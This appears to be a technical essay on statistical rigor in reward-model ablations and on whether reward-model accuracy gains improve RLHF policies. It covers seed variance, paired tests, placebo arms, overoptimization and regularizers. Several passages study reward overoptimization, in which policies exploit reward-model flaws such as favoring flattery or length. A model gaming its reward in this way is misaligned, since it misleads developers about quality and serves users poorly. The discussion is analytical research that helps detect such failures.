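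Tuning that does nothing can still appear to help if a team reports its best test score. Suppose 20 settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the 20 will score about 0.56 points above the average, while a baseline that ran once has no such advantage. Picking the best checkpoint on the test benchmark inflates the result in the same way. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of AI agents for machine learning work, avoids both problems by evaluating every run's final checkpoint, without choosing a seed or checkpoint based on test performance.

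The usual remedy is to choose settings on separate validation data, but the choice of metric matters. Mahadik and colleagues found that the setting with the lowest validation loss was on average about halfway between the best and the worst on their benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst on chat. For the 4B model, the best learning rates for chat benchmarks and for benchmarks with fixed answers differed by a factor of five. A team that picks its metric after seeing the results can therefore often find one that favors its method.

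*Pre-DPO* (2025) reports tuning each method separately. It tried seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of settings for SimPO, then four learning rates for each method's two best settings. This is fairer than using shared defaults, although DPO still got fewer trials.

### Sampling error on shared test pairs

Suppose a placebo arm scores 72% and the real arm 73% on 2,985 test pairs, the size of the original RewardBench. If the two models had been tested on separate samples, the standard error would be 0.82 points for each accuracy and 1.16 points for the difference, so a one-point gain would be weak evidence that the real arm is better.

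But both models judge the same pairs and agree on most of them. If they disagree on 6%, or about 180 pairs, a one-point gain means the real arm is right on 105 of those and the placebo arm on the other 75. The standard error of the difference is then about √180/2,985, or 0.45 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired calculation whenever two models share a test set.

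McNemar's test uses the same counts. If b is the number of pairs that only the real arm ranks correctly and c the number that only the placebo arm does, the version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Here it equals 29²/180, or 4.7, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.03. The 2,805 pairs on which the models agree don't enter the formula.

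A paired bootstrap gives a similar answer by simulation. It draws 2,985 pairs from the test set with replacement, recomputes the difference in accuracy and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences form the confidence interval. When several pairs share a prompt, the bootstrap should draw prompts and keep all the pairs for each one, because a model that misjudges one of these pairs is more likely to misjudge the others. With four pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.57 points, and the one-point gain is no longer significant.

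### Variation between training runs

The seed usually sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the spread between seeds as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all". McNemar's test compares two trained networks, and two runs of the same arm can differ significantly, so a significant result may reflect a lucky seed.

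If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and each arm has five seeds, training variation adds a standard error of 0.3 × √(2/5), or 0.19 points, to the difference between the real and placebo arms. Combined with the 0.45 points from the test pairs, the total standard error is √(0.45² + 0.19²), or 0.49 points. This estimate is slightly too high, because part of the 6% disagreement is seed noise that averages out. A true one-point signal gain would reach significance only about half the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would need about 6,600 test pairs.

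A signal gain of half a point cannot be detected reliably with five seeds, however large the test set, because the standard error would have to be below 0.18 points and training variation alone contributes 0.19. Twenty seeds per arm and about 26,000 test pairs would be enough.

A standard deviation of 0.3 points is also optimistic for many experiments. On HelpSteer2, PerSPL's accuracy varied by that much, but the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's varied by 3.7 points. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that training variation was about twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark.

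Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured sources of variance on five tasks by changing one at a time, with 200 runs for each source of training randomness. The choice of data caused the most variance. Initial weights and data order each usually caused less than half as much, and hyperparameter search caused about as much as initial weights. In their simulations, comparing single runs produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. They proposed measuring how often one method beats the other across matched runs, with 75% as the standard for a meaningful advantage. This rule produced about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements.

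They also found that repeating runs with new initial weights adds surprisingly little precision. Even where this worked best, many such runs were only as precise as two fully independent ones, because they all shared the same data split and hyperparameters. Varying the data split and data order as well made the results much more precise without extra compute.

Confidence intervals are wide when there are very few seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean in each direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With five matched seeds, an exact two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 1/16, or 0.0625, even if all five differences favor the same arm. Xu and colleagues computed their intervals by resampling five seed differences 20,000 times, and such an interval excludes zero whenever all five differences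 have the same sign. They present these intervals as descriptive, and five seeds don't support much more than that.

### Current practice with seeds

Many papers still report less than this. Khorasani and colleagues use seed 42 for all their sensitivity comparisons, and their intervals don't account for retraining or the selection of settings. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs, citing common practice and prohibitive cost. Cost is a reasonable excuse in pretraining but a weaker one for small preference-training experiments. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, completed about 240 training runs for roughly $705.

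Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants of its loss on grade-school math problems, using five seeds each. None was significantly better after correction for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss brings negligible gains, but the experiment could easily have missed large ones. The best variant, ORPO, averaged 4.1 points above plain DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, and missed significance only because the corrected threshold was 0.0026. Plain DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds. A variant with the same spread would need a true gain of at least 5.5 points to reach significance 80% of the time, far more than the 1 point the paper states. The variants also ran at their published default settings, so the study doesn't show how well they would perform with tuning.

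Li's more useful discovery may be a bug in how the code set its seeds. The PyTorch tool that orders data for distributed training has its own seed, which Li's code had never changed. As a result, plain DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three supposedly different seeds. After the fix, three seeds averaged 49.08% with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. A false spread of zero makes any difference between methods look certain, so teams should check that different seeds produce different models. The bug also casts doubt on the comparison of the loss variants, because 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses across all five seeds even though their reported accuracies varied.

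### Multiple comparisons and Reward Auditor

Six arms allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If all six arms were equally good and the tests were independent, at least one test would have a p-value below 0.05 about 54% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0033 here. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) instead analyzes all the language models together in one statistical model that also accounts for related questions.

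The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results a team declares significant. With L tests, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank/L, and calls that result and every earlier one significant.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a version of this procedure in *Reward Auditor* to audit 26 existing reward models. They altered test pairs in ten ways, such as adding typos to the prompts or translating the responses, and measured how much each model's predicted probability for the preferred response fell. If an alteration has no systematic effect, a fall and a rise of the same size are equally likely. The test therefore flips the sign of each pair's change at random and recalculates the average change relative to its spread. The p-value comes from the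 same formula as in the conditional randomization test, with these sign flips in place of the redrawn ratings. On chat pairs, translating the responses significantly lowered the predicted probability for the preferred response in 22 of the 26 models.

This procedure tests a finished model's scores, so it can show that translation makes a particular model less confident, but not what in its training caused the weakness. If a team used the same test to compare one network from the real arm with one from the placebo arm, a significant result would show only that these two networks differ, as two seeds of the same arm might. To find out whether the side signal caused a gain, the team has to permute whole training runs between the arms instead of results within a pair of networks.

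Zang and colleagues also trained policies with ten of the models in altered and unaltered conditions. Policies trained with more vulnerable reward models did worse under the altered conditions, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between vulnerability and performance. They picked five models with low risk and five with high risk, which makes a strong correlation more likely than in a random sample.

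### Implementation details that move scores

When a language model samples its answers, repeating an evaluation changes the score. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across evaluation seeds on math benchmarks, one of which has only 30 questions. Scoring with a reward model involves no sampling, so the same model and data should give the same accuracy.

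The same reward model can get different scores on the same data. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* began when a user scored one reward model on UltraFeedback three times, changing only the batch size, the number of texts the model processes at once. Accuracy was 42.9% with a batch size of 1, 47.6% with 2 and 48.0% with 3. That 5-point change is larger than most gains from side signals.

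The investigation found several causes. One type of model scored five copies of the same text between −1.98 and −2.74 when it processed them in one batch. Some software cut off the marker at the end of a long text, where the model reads out its score. Other models had the wrong number of outputs or ran with the wrong chat template, the format that separates the user's words from the model's. Even after the fixes, a stronger model's accuracy on 985 prompts varied with batch size, from 76.4% to 77.6%. The post concludes that an error of 1–3% is unavoidable on most results.

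The post's explanation is that models with small reward gaps are more sensitive to numerical noise, which would matter for label smoothing because it shrinks gaps. The post's figures don't clearly support this, since accuracy varied by about one point both for a model with an average gap of 2.6 and for one with a gap of 0.8. Ablations should score every arm with the same code, batch size and hardware, and should never copy a baseline's accuracy from another paper.

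### A protocol for the confidence ratings

In the earlier example, annotators rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and the team uses these ratings as soft labels. The team claims that the ratings improve its reward model because they carry information about the pairs. Before training, it writes down the following plan.

The ablation has four arms: a tuned baseline without ratings, fully permuted ratings, ratings permuted within strata, and the real ratings. Pairs in the same stratum share an annotator and a band of length difference. A constant rating amounts to uniform label smoothing, so tuning ε in the baseline makes a separate constant-rating arm unnecessary. Soft labels add no training steps, so the ablation needs no compute-matched arm. All arms use the same pairs and choices, so more careful annotation can't explain a difference between them.

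The baseline and the real arm each get 20 tuning trials over the same ranges of learning rate, weight decay, training length and average ε. The real arm's trials also cover how far ε varies with the rating. The team selects settings by accuracy on validation pairs. Both permuted arms copy the real arm's settings. This may put them at a disadvantage, so the tuned baseline serves as a check against reading too much into their results. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20% to 30% of a run can give useful rankings of settings, but overfitting often appears later, so the team runs every trial to the end.

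**Seeds.** After tuning, each arm runs with the same ten new seeds, for a total of 80 runs including tuning. Every permuted run draws a new permutation, because ten runs on a single permutation would all reflect the chance effects of that one shuffle. This matters most in small datasets.

**Metrics.** The main metric is the final checkpoint's accuracy on 6,600 pairs whose prompts don't appear in training or validation. With the same assumptions as before, the standard error of a difference between arms is 0.33 points, so the team has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.9 points. The team computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap that resamples both prompts and seeds. The claim requires the real ratings to beat both the full permutation and the tuned baseline at the 5% level. Because both tests must succeed, they need no correction for multiple comparisons. The team also names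 four secondary comparisons, each with a significance threshold of 0.0125. One compares the real ratings with the stratified permutation, and the other three compare them with the baseline on pairs of similar length, on new annotators and on *RewardBench 2*.

The table gives invented results and how the team would read them.

| Tuned baseline | Full permutation | Permutation within strata | Real ratings | Reading |
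|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 73.3% | The ratings add information about individual pairs. |
| 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% | The useful information is mostly about length or which annotators are reliable. |
| 72.0% | 70.8% | 70.9% | 72.1% | Misplaced ratings do harm, but real ones add nothing to a tuned baseline. |
| 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 72.1% | Any gain over an untuned baseline came from regularization. |
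| 70.9% | 72.1% | 72.0% | 72.1% | Varied smoothing helps, but made-up ratings work as well. |

Real results may be less clear. If the real ratings beat the full permutation by 0.3 points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to 0.95. The team then can't claim a signal gain or rule out one of nearly a point. Whether to add more seeds and test pairs depends on how much a gain of that size would matter.

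## When reward model gains do and do not improve the policy

The protocol for the confidence ratings measures accuracy on held-out pairs, but developers build reward models to improve a policy, and a gain in accuracy may not do that. One reason is that regularization can change the size of reward gaps without changing any rankings, and that alone can make a policy trained with reinforcement learning better or worse.

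### From reward gaps to response probabilities

The formula for the ideal policy that underlies DPO also gives its odds of writing response A rather than response B to the same prompt:

π(A|x) / π(B|x) = [π_ref(A|x) / π_ref(B|x)] · exp(d/β),

where d is A's score minus B's. At β = 1, a gap of 4 multiplies the starting model's odds by 55, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Suppose the starting model writes A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. With a gap of 4, the ideal policy writes A 86% of the time, but with a gap of 2 it does so only 45% of the time. Both reward models rank A first.

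This is why halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β. β is usually far below 1. Malik and colleagues set it to 0.05 in their main policy experiments, and at that value a gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 55.

Label smoothing shrinks reward gaps, and it shrinks them by a larger factor when annotators agree more. With ε = 0.1, the gap that minimizes the loss falls from 0.85 to 0.66 (78% of the original) for a pair on which 70% of annotators prefer A. If 95% prefer A, it falls from 2.94 to 1.82 (62%). Because these factors differ, no single change to β can undo both reductions.

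A team that compares a smoothed and an unsmoothed reward model at the same β is partly comparing two strengths of KL penalty, because smoothing shrinks reward gaps and so acts like a larger β. If the unsmoothed policy had drifted too far from its starting model, smoothing will seem to help, although raising β might have helped just as much. If the policy had barely moved, smoothing will seem to hurt. A constant margin widens the gaps and so acts like a smaller β.

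### Taking scale out of the comparison

Multiplying the scores by a positive constant doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, and some training algorithms also cancel the effect of rescaling. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) draws several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training favors a response. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do scores of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Rescaling cancels completely only if the KL penalty enters the objective separately. If the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the scores before normalizing them, halving the scores still doubles the penalty's relative weight.

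GRPO's normalization also discards the scale of the score differences within a group. Scores of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 give the same advantages as scores of 1, 2 and 3, so a reward model that correctly scores three responses as nearly equal has the same influence on the policy as one that scores them far apart. If confidence ratings mainly help a reward model learn which prompts are the ones where the choice of response matters, GRPO discards much of what they added.

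The simplest way to compare reward models fairly is to put their scores on the same scale. This can be done by scoring one set of responses from the starting policy with every reward model, then dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation. A more thorough approach is to train policies at several values of β for each reward model, measure how far each policy has moved from the starting policy, and compare policies that have moved equally far. This takes several times as much compute, but it also works for changes that rescaling can't undo, such as smoothing.

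### Reward variance

Reward models with the same overall scale can still differ in how they spread their scores over the responses a particular policy writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the variance of these scores within a prompt. If a policy's likely responses all score between 0.50 and 0.52, the scores provide little signal for training, even if the reward model ranks those responses perfectly and gives very different scores to responses the policy almost never writes.

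The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time, and the actual delay can be longer. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, even a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily slowly, while an almost entirely inaccurate one can train it fast. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above all the others, and ranking the rest in the wrong order does little harm.

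The reward variance depends on both the policy and the reward model. A reward model that gives a high score to only one excellent response provides useful feedback to a policy that sometimes generates that response, but almost none to a policy that never does. So no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They varied the share of training pairs that came from the policy and took the rest from UltraFeedback. A strong existing reward model supplied all the labels and served as the gold reward. They made a sixth model by compressing the gold reward, which kept its ranking of responses but moved their scores closer together. They then put all the models on a common scale.

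| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on an imperfect reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only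 six reward models, and the negative correlations are due in large part to the compressed model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow.

High variance is an advantage mainly in short training runs. With longer training, policies trained with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner, and their gold reward sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the starting model. Which reward model looks better can therefore depend on whether the policies are compared after the same number of steps or at the same KL.

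In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The best reward model differed from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but not in the gold reward.

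A placebo comparison should report reward variance alongside accuracy. Training on shuffled ratings could widen or narrow the reward gaps between a policy's typical responses without adding preference information, and that alone would make the policy learn faster or slower.

### Overoptimization

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as the gold reward for others and measured how quality falls when a policy overoptimizes a reward model. They found that larger reward models and more training data reduce this loss of quality.

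Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyze the simplest case, in which a response's score is its gold reward plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, accuracy determines the correlation ρ between score and gold reward:

ρ = sin(π(accuracy − ½)),

where π is the number 3.14… and accuracy means agreement with the gold ranking. Best-of-n then improves the gold reward by ρ times as much as a perfect reward model would. At 70% accuracy ρ is 0.59, and at 72% it is 0.64. In this model, the two-point gain from the confidence ratings would increase the benefit of best-of-n by about 8%, whatever the value of n.

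In this simple case the gold reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. It falls only if errors such as overvaluing flattery become more common among the highest-scoring responses. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor measure of such errors, because few of those pairs contain the extreme responses that optimization finds. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns with best-of-n. Depending on which reward model they used as the gold reward, the gold scores for nearly every other model either held steady or dropped noticeably, although the accuracies were similar.

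*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which write out a judgment instead of producing only a score. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B did about equally well on three benchmarks, and the researchers used each to train the same 8B policy with the same setup. Rewards rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the other policy's average score on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed. One pair of models can't show how often this happens, but it does show that reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce different policies.

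### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Wen and colleagues also measured how closely accuracy tracks the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on data with different proportions of flipped labels and used each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. For every pair of models, they calculated the share of the possible improvement in gold reward that a policy achieved by optimizing the other model. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which they ran without a KL penalty.

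These correlations probably overstate how much accuracy can predict about real reward models. Random flips mostly make a model learn the same preferences less well, whereas real reward models also differ in their biases. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, so they are far from independent.

Calibration was a poor predictor of policy performance, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. The weak correlation for best-of-n is expected, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. But the PPO result weakens the case for counting better calibration as a benefit of a side signal, especially since random label flips can improve calibration too.

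Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, ran one of the few experiments that ended with human judgments. They chose nine prominent reward models with high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top response was labeled preferred, and a response at a randomly drawn lower rank was labeled rejected. They then trained one DPO policy per reward model and collected 12,190 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who didn't know which models they were comparing. The training pairs depend only on the order of the scores, so reward scale can't explain the results.

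The best policy scored 1216 on the Arena's Elo-like scale and the worst 1172, which means the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The Llama model they were trained from scored 1178, and four of the nine reward models produced policies that scored slightly lower than that, though within the margin of error. Among these nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

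Frick and colleagues had picked models that all did well on RewardBench, so the remaining differences may have reflected tuning to the benchmark more than quality. A negative correlation in such a narrow group therefore doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy on a different test, 16,038 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, was the best predictor they found. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they gave more weight to the categories in which a reward model did worst. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. But the preferences and the final votes came from the same website, so a shared taste in style could account for some of the agreement. Controlling for style lowered the correlation slightly.

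Later benchmarks are designed to predict policy performance better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some don't harm a policy during training and others help it. The paper's "harm-aware" versions of accuracy usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy did across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

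### Better reward models, similar policies

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares 13B and 70B reward models trained on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of datasets. The researchers used them to select the best of 16 responses and, separately, to train a 13B policy with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.8 on the full set of tests and 46.0% on grade-school math.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO | Math after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO |
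|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 | 53.0% | 26.1% |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 | 51.0% | 25.7% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 | 58.0% | 26.7% |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 | 51.5% | 31.6% |

Training the 13B reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by 18.8 points but lowered the PPO policy's average score by 0.6. All three improved reward models did better than the original at best-of-16, but only one produced a better policy on average. The results also depend on the test, since the 70B mixture model gave the best result on AlpacaEval 2 but a poor one on math.

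The prompts used in policy training explain part of this. A reward model that judges math answers better can't help a policy much if the policy rarely gets math questions during training. When the researchers trained the policy on prompts from the math test's training set, both 70B reward models improved its math score significantly, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model, however, did worse with math prompts than with UltraFeedback prompts.

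Malik and colleagues found a similar plateau. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Some of the reward models started from a Tulu model, and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different later training. The best-of-16 scores come from the same starting policy but a somewhat different set of tests, so the last two columns of the table aren't directly comparable.

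| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, trained on similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Tulu, deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

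In the first group, reward models that differed by as much as 19 points on *RewardBench 2* produced policies with no visible difference in quality. The correlation between reward model score and policy score is about −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero for nine models, and the second-lowest scorer produced the best policy. All nine policies ended close to 60.3, the score of a Tulu model trained with DPO on the same preference data. The poor reward models produced worse policies, so accuracy mattered up to a point, after which something else limited the policy.

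Tuning may have reduced the differences between reward models. For each one, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint across several hyperparameter settings, so a reward model that led to overoptimization later in training could still get a good score. This is a reasonable way to use a reward model, but the scores don't show how closely a developer would have to monitor training.

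The last group of reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them barely improved. These models could evidently judge the starting policy's responses, so the problem must have come from how their scores worked as a training signal or from the responses the policy wrote later. Reward scale is an obvious possible cause, but the gap remained when the researchers lowered β from 0.05 to 0.0325, though a larger change might have mattered. Low reward variance is also possible and would fit Razin and colleagues' theory, but these results don't test it.

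Across 113 reward models, *RewardBench 2* scores correlated strongly (0.87) with average best-of-16 performance. Those models varied in quality much more than a real and a placebo arm would. If a 19-point difference on the benchmark can disappear after PPO, a side signal that adds one or two points of accuracy will rarely have a measurable effect on the PPO-trained policy.

### A claim that moderate accuracy is best

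In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that policies do best with moderately accurate reward models and worse with highly accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer ambiguous factual questions, using separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied each reward model's accuracy by stopping its training at different points. In all three tasks, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

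This result is hard to interpret because the judges that scored the final policies were other reward models, barely more accurate than the best ones under test. The judges were only 69.6% accurate on relevance, 77.8% on factuality and 70.9% on completeness, compared with 69%, 77% and 70% for the most accurate reward models under test. Their scores therefore can't reliably show that those models were too accurate.

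Chance could also produce the pattern. If ten reward models were equally useful and the policies differed only by noise, the most accurate reward model would produce the best policy only one time in ten. The accuracy of these reward models also rose and fell with their training time, which affects the size of their reward gaps. Chen and colleagues found that the most useful relevance model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one, as the theory of reward variance would predict. For factuality, however, the most useful model gave less variable rewards than the most accurate one.

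Accuracy alone doesn't seem to determine which reward model trains the best policy. This also holds for DPO-PoP, whose most accurate variant had a lower win rate than a less accurate one.

### A text-generation loss that improved policies

Regularization can improve a policy substantially. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses a weakness in how developers usually build reward models, which is to replace a language model's output layer with a new scoring layer that has random weights. Early in training, the random layer sends misleading updates into the rest of the network and can distort features that the model learned from far more text than the preference data contain.

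Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the original output layer next to the scoring layer and trains both at once. The loss is

(1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text,

where L_reward is the Bradley-Terry loss and α sets the weight of the text loss. In the simplest version, which was also the most stable, L_text trains the network to generate the preferred response. The network's internal features then have to remain useful for writing text while they adapt to scoring it.

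GRM needs no additional preference data, but its text loss uses the labels to determine which response the network learns to write, so the loss is not a pure regularizer in the sense used here. A placebo arm could train the network to generate a randomly chosen response from each pair. If that worked equally well, preserving the language features would be enough to explain the gain. Yang and colleagues' baselines don't include this arm.

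On RewardBench, GRM raised a 7B model's accuracy from 68.2% to 78.3% with 40,000 training pairs and from 76.3% to 79.5% with 400,000. A larger gain with less data is typical of a regularizer. Label smoothing followed the same pattern at 7B, adding 3.9 points with the smaller dataset and nothing with the larger one. This is the reverse of the earlier results for a 2B model.

For the policy experiments, Yang and colleagues used a 7B reward model trained on all the preference data as the gold reward. They trained new reward models on 20,000 pairs labeled by the gold model, then used them for best-of-n selection, increasing n from 1 to 405. At 7B, selecting with GRM raised the average gold score by 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary reward model, whose gold score leveled off or fell at large n. If the gold scores follow the Bradley-Terry scale, the difference of 1.0 means that the gold model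 gives GRM's selection about a 73% chance of being preferred to the ordinary model's.

With PPO, the policies trained on the baseline reward models lost gold reward early on, even as the scores from those models rose. The GRM policies kept gaining gold reward. With 25% of the labels flipped, the GRM policy still reached a gold score above 1.0 without a large drop.

The best-of-n result is better evidence than the PPO result that GRM ranks responses more accurately, because the scale of the rewards can't affect it. In PPO, part of the benefit could come from smaller reward gaps, which act like a larger KL coefficient β. GRM's loss gives the Bradley-Terry term a weight below 1, so smaller gaps would be unsurprising. Comparing GRM with the ordinary reward model at several KL penalties would show how much of the PPO gain remains.

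Accuracy and policy quality were also mismatched among the baselines. Adding a margin to the 7B model lowered RewardBench accuracy from 68.2% to 62.8% with 40,000 pairs, and from 76.3% to 74.5% with 400,000. But in the best-of-n experiments, which used different labels, the margin made the reward model more robust. Averaging several reward models or taking their lowest score also helped, though less than GRM did.

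All these policy gains are measured in gold reward, and the gold model learned from the same collection of preferences, so people might not prefer GRM's policies by a similar margin.

### Scores that sum to zero

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces overfitting in reward models to how they calculate scores. The final layer multiplies the network's internal representation of a response by a set of weights. A representation with unusually large values can therefore produce an extreme score, and Bradley-Terry training makes these representations increasingly uneven in size.

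Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization penalizes the reward model when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. The penalty contains no information about which response is better, and it doesn't directly limit reward gaps, since scores of 5 and −5 also add up to zero. It mainly discourages giving both responses to a prompt high scores or both low scores.

In theory, such shared shifts shouldn't affect the policy, since only differences between scores do. Any improvement must come from the penalty's effect on the features the network learns. Xie and colleagues found that a batch-level penalty on rewards hardly changed accuracy in their well-tuned setup, so this effect may depend on how the baseline was trained.

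Hong and colleagues report that their regularized 8B reward model was more than 5% more accurate than the ordinary one on complex tasks in RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between responses. They then trained policies with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with the regularized reward model had a 7% higher win rate and wrote responses that were 40% shorter.

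This gain is more convincing because the responses were also shorter. AI judges tend to favor long answers, so a policy that exploited that bias would have become wordier. The ordinary reward model had probably rewarded length beyond its value to the reader, and the penalty seems to have reduced that tendency without any data on which long answers were unnecessary.

Developers who only want a better policy have no reason to reject a gain like this just because it came from regularization. If a sum-to-zero penalty or a text-generation loss works as well as confidence ratings would, they can save the cost of collecting the ratings.

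### Policy tests for the confidence ratings

The team from the earlier protocol can extend its four-arm comparison to policies, starting with best-of-n. It samples 16 responses to each of several thousand new prompts, and the reward models from all four arms select from the same responses. Any difference in quality then comes from the selections, which don't depend on reward scale. When two arms select the same response, the team needs only one judgment. The judges should be people or a model that wasn't trained on the team's labels.

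Reinforcement learning requires more runs. The team matches the reward scale across arms, trains policies at three or more values of β for each arm, and compares their quality at equal KL. It also reports each reward model's variance and accuracy on responses from the starting policy. The reward models should come from the same lineage as the policy, and the prompts should resemble those in the preference data, because a mismatch in either could obscure the effect of the ratings. As before, each arm needs reward models from several seeds.

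Suppose that real ratings raise the reward model's accuracy by 1.3 points over shuffled ratings, but policies from both arms beat the baseline's policies 55% of the time. The real ratings then carry information that didn't benefit the policy. Perhaps they helped the reward model rank responses that this policy seldom writes, or the policy had already reached a plateau like the one Malik and colleagues observed.

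If best-of-n shows a clear signal gain and reinforcement learning doesn't, the team has reason to check the reward variance, the prompts and the training setup before giving up on the ratings. If neither method shows a clear signal gain, predicting the annotators' choices more accurately may be of little use to the people who will use the policy.

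## Random rewards as a control on policy gains

A policy can improve during reinforcement learning without learning anything from the reward. Suppose it writes four responses to a prompt, and coin tosses give two a reward of 1 and the other two 0. GRPO converts these rewards into advantages of 1 and −1, so training makes two responses more likely and two less likely, just as it would if a reward model had picked them. Over many prompts these changes should largely cancel out, but the policy can still drift far in a single run, and the optimizer may move the policy more readily in some directions than others.

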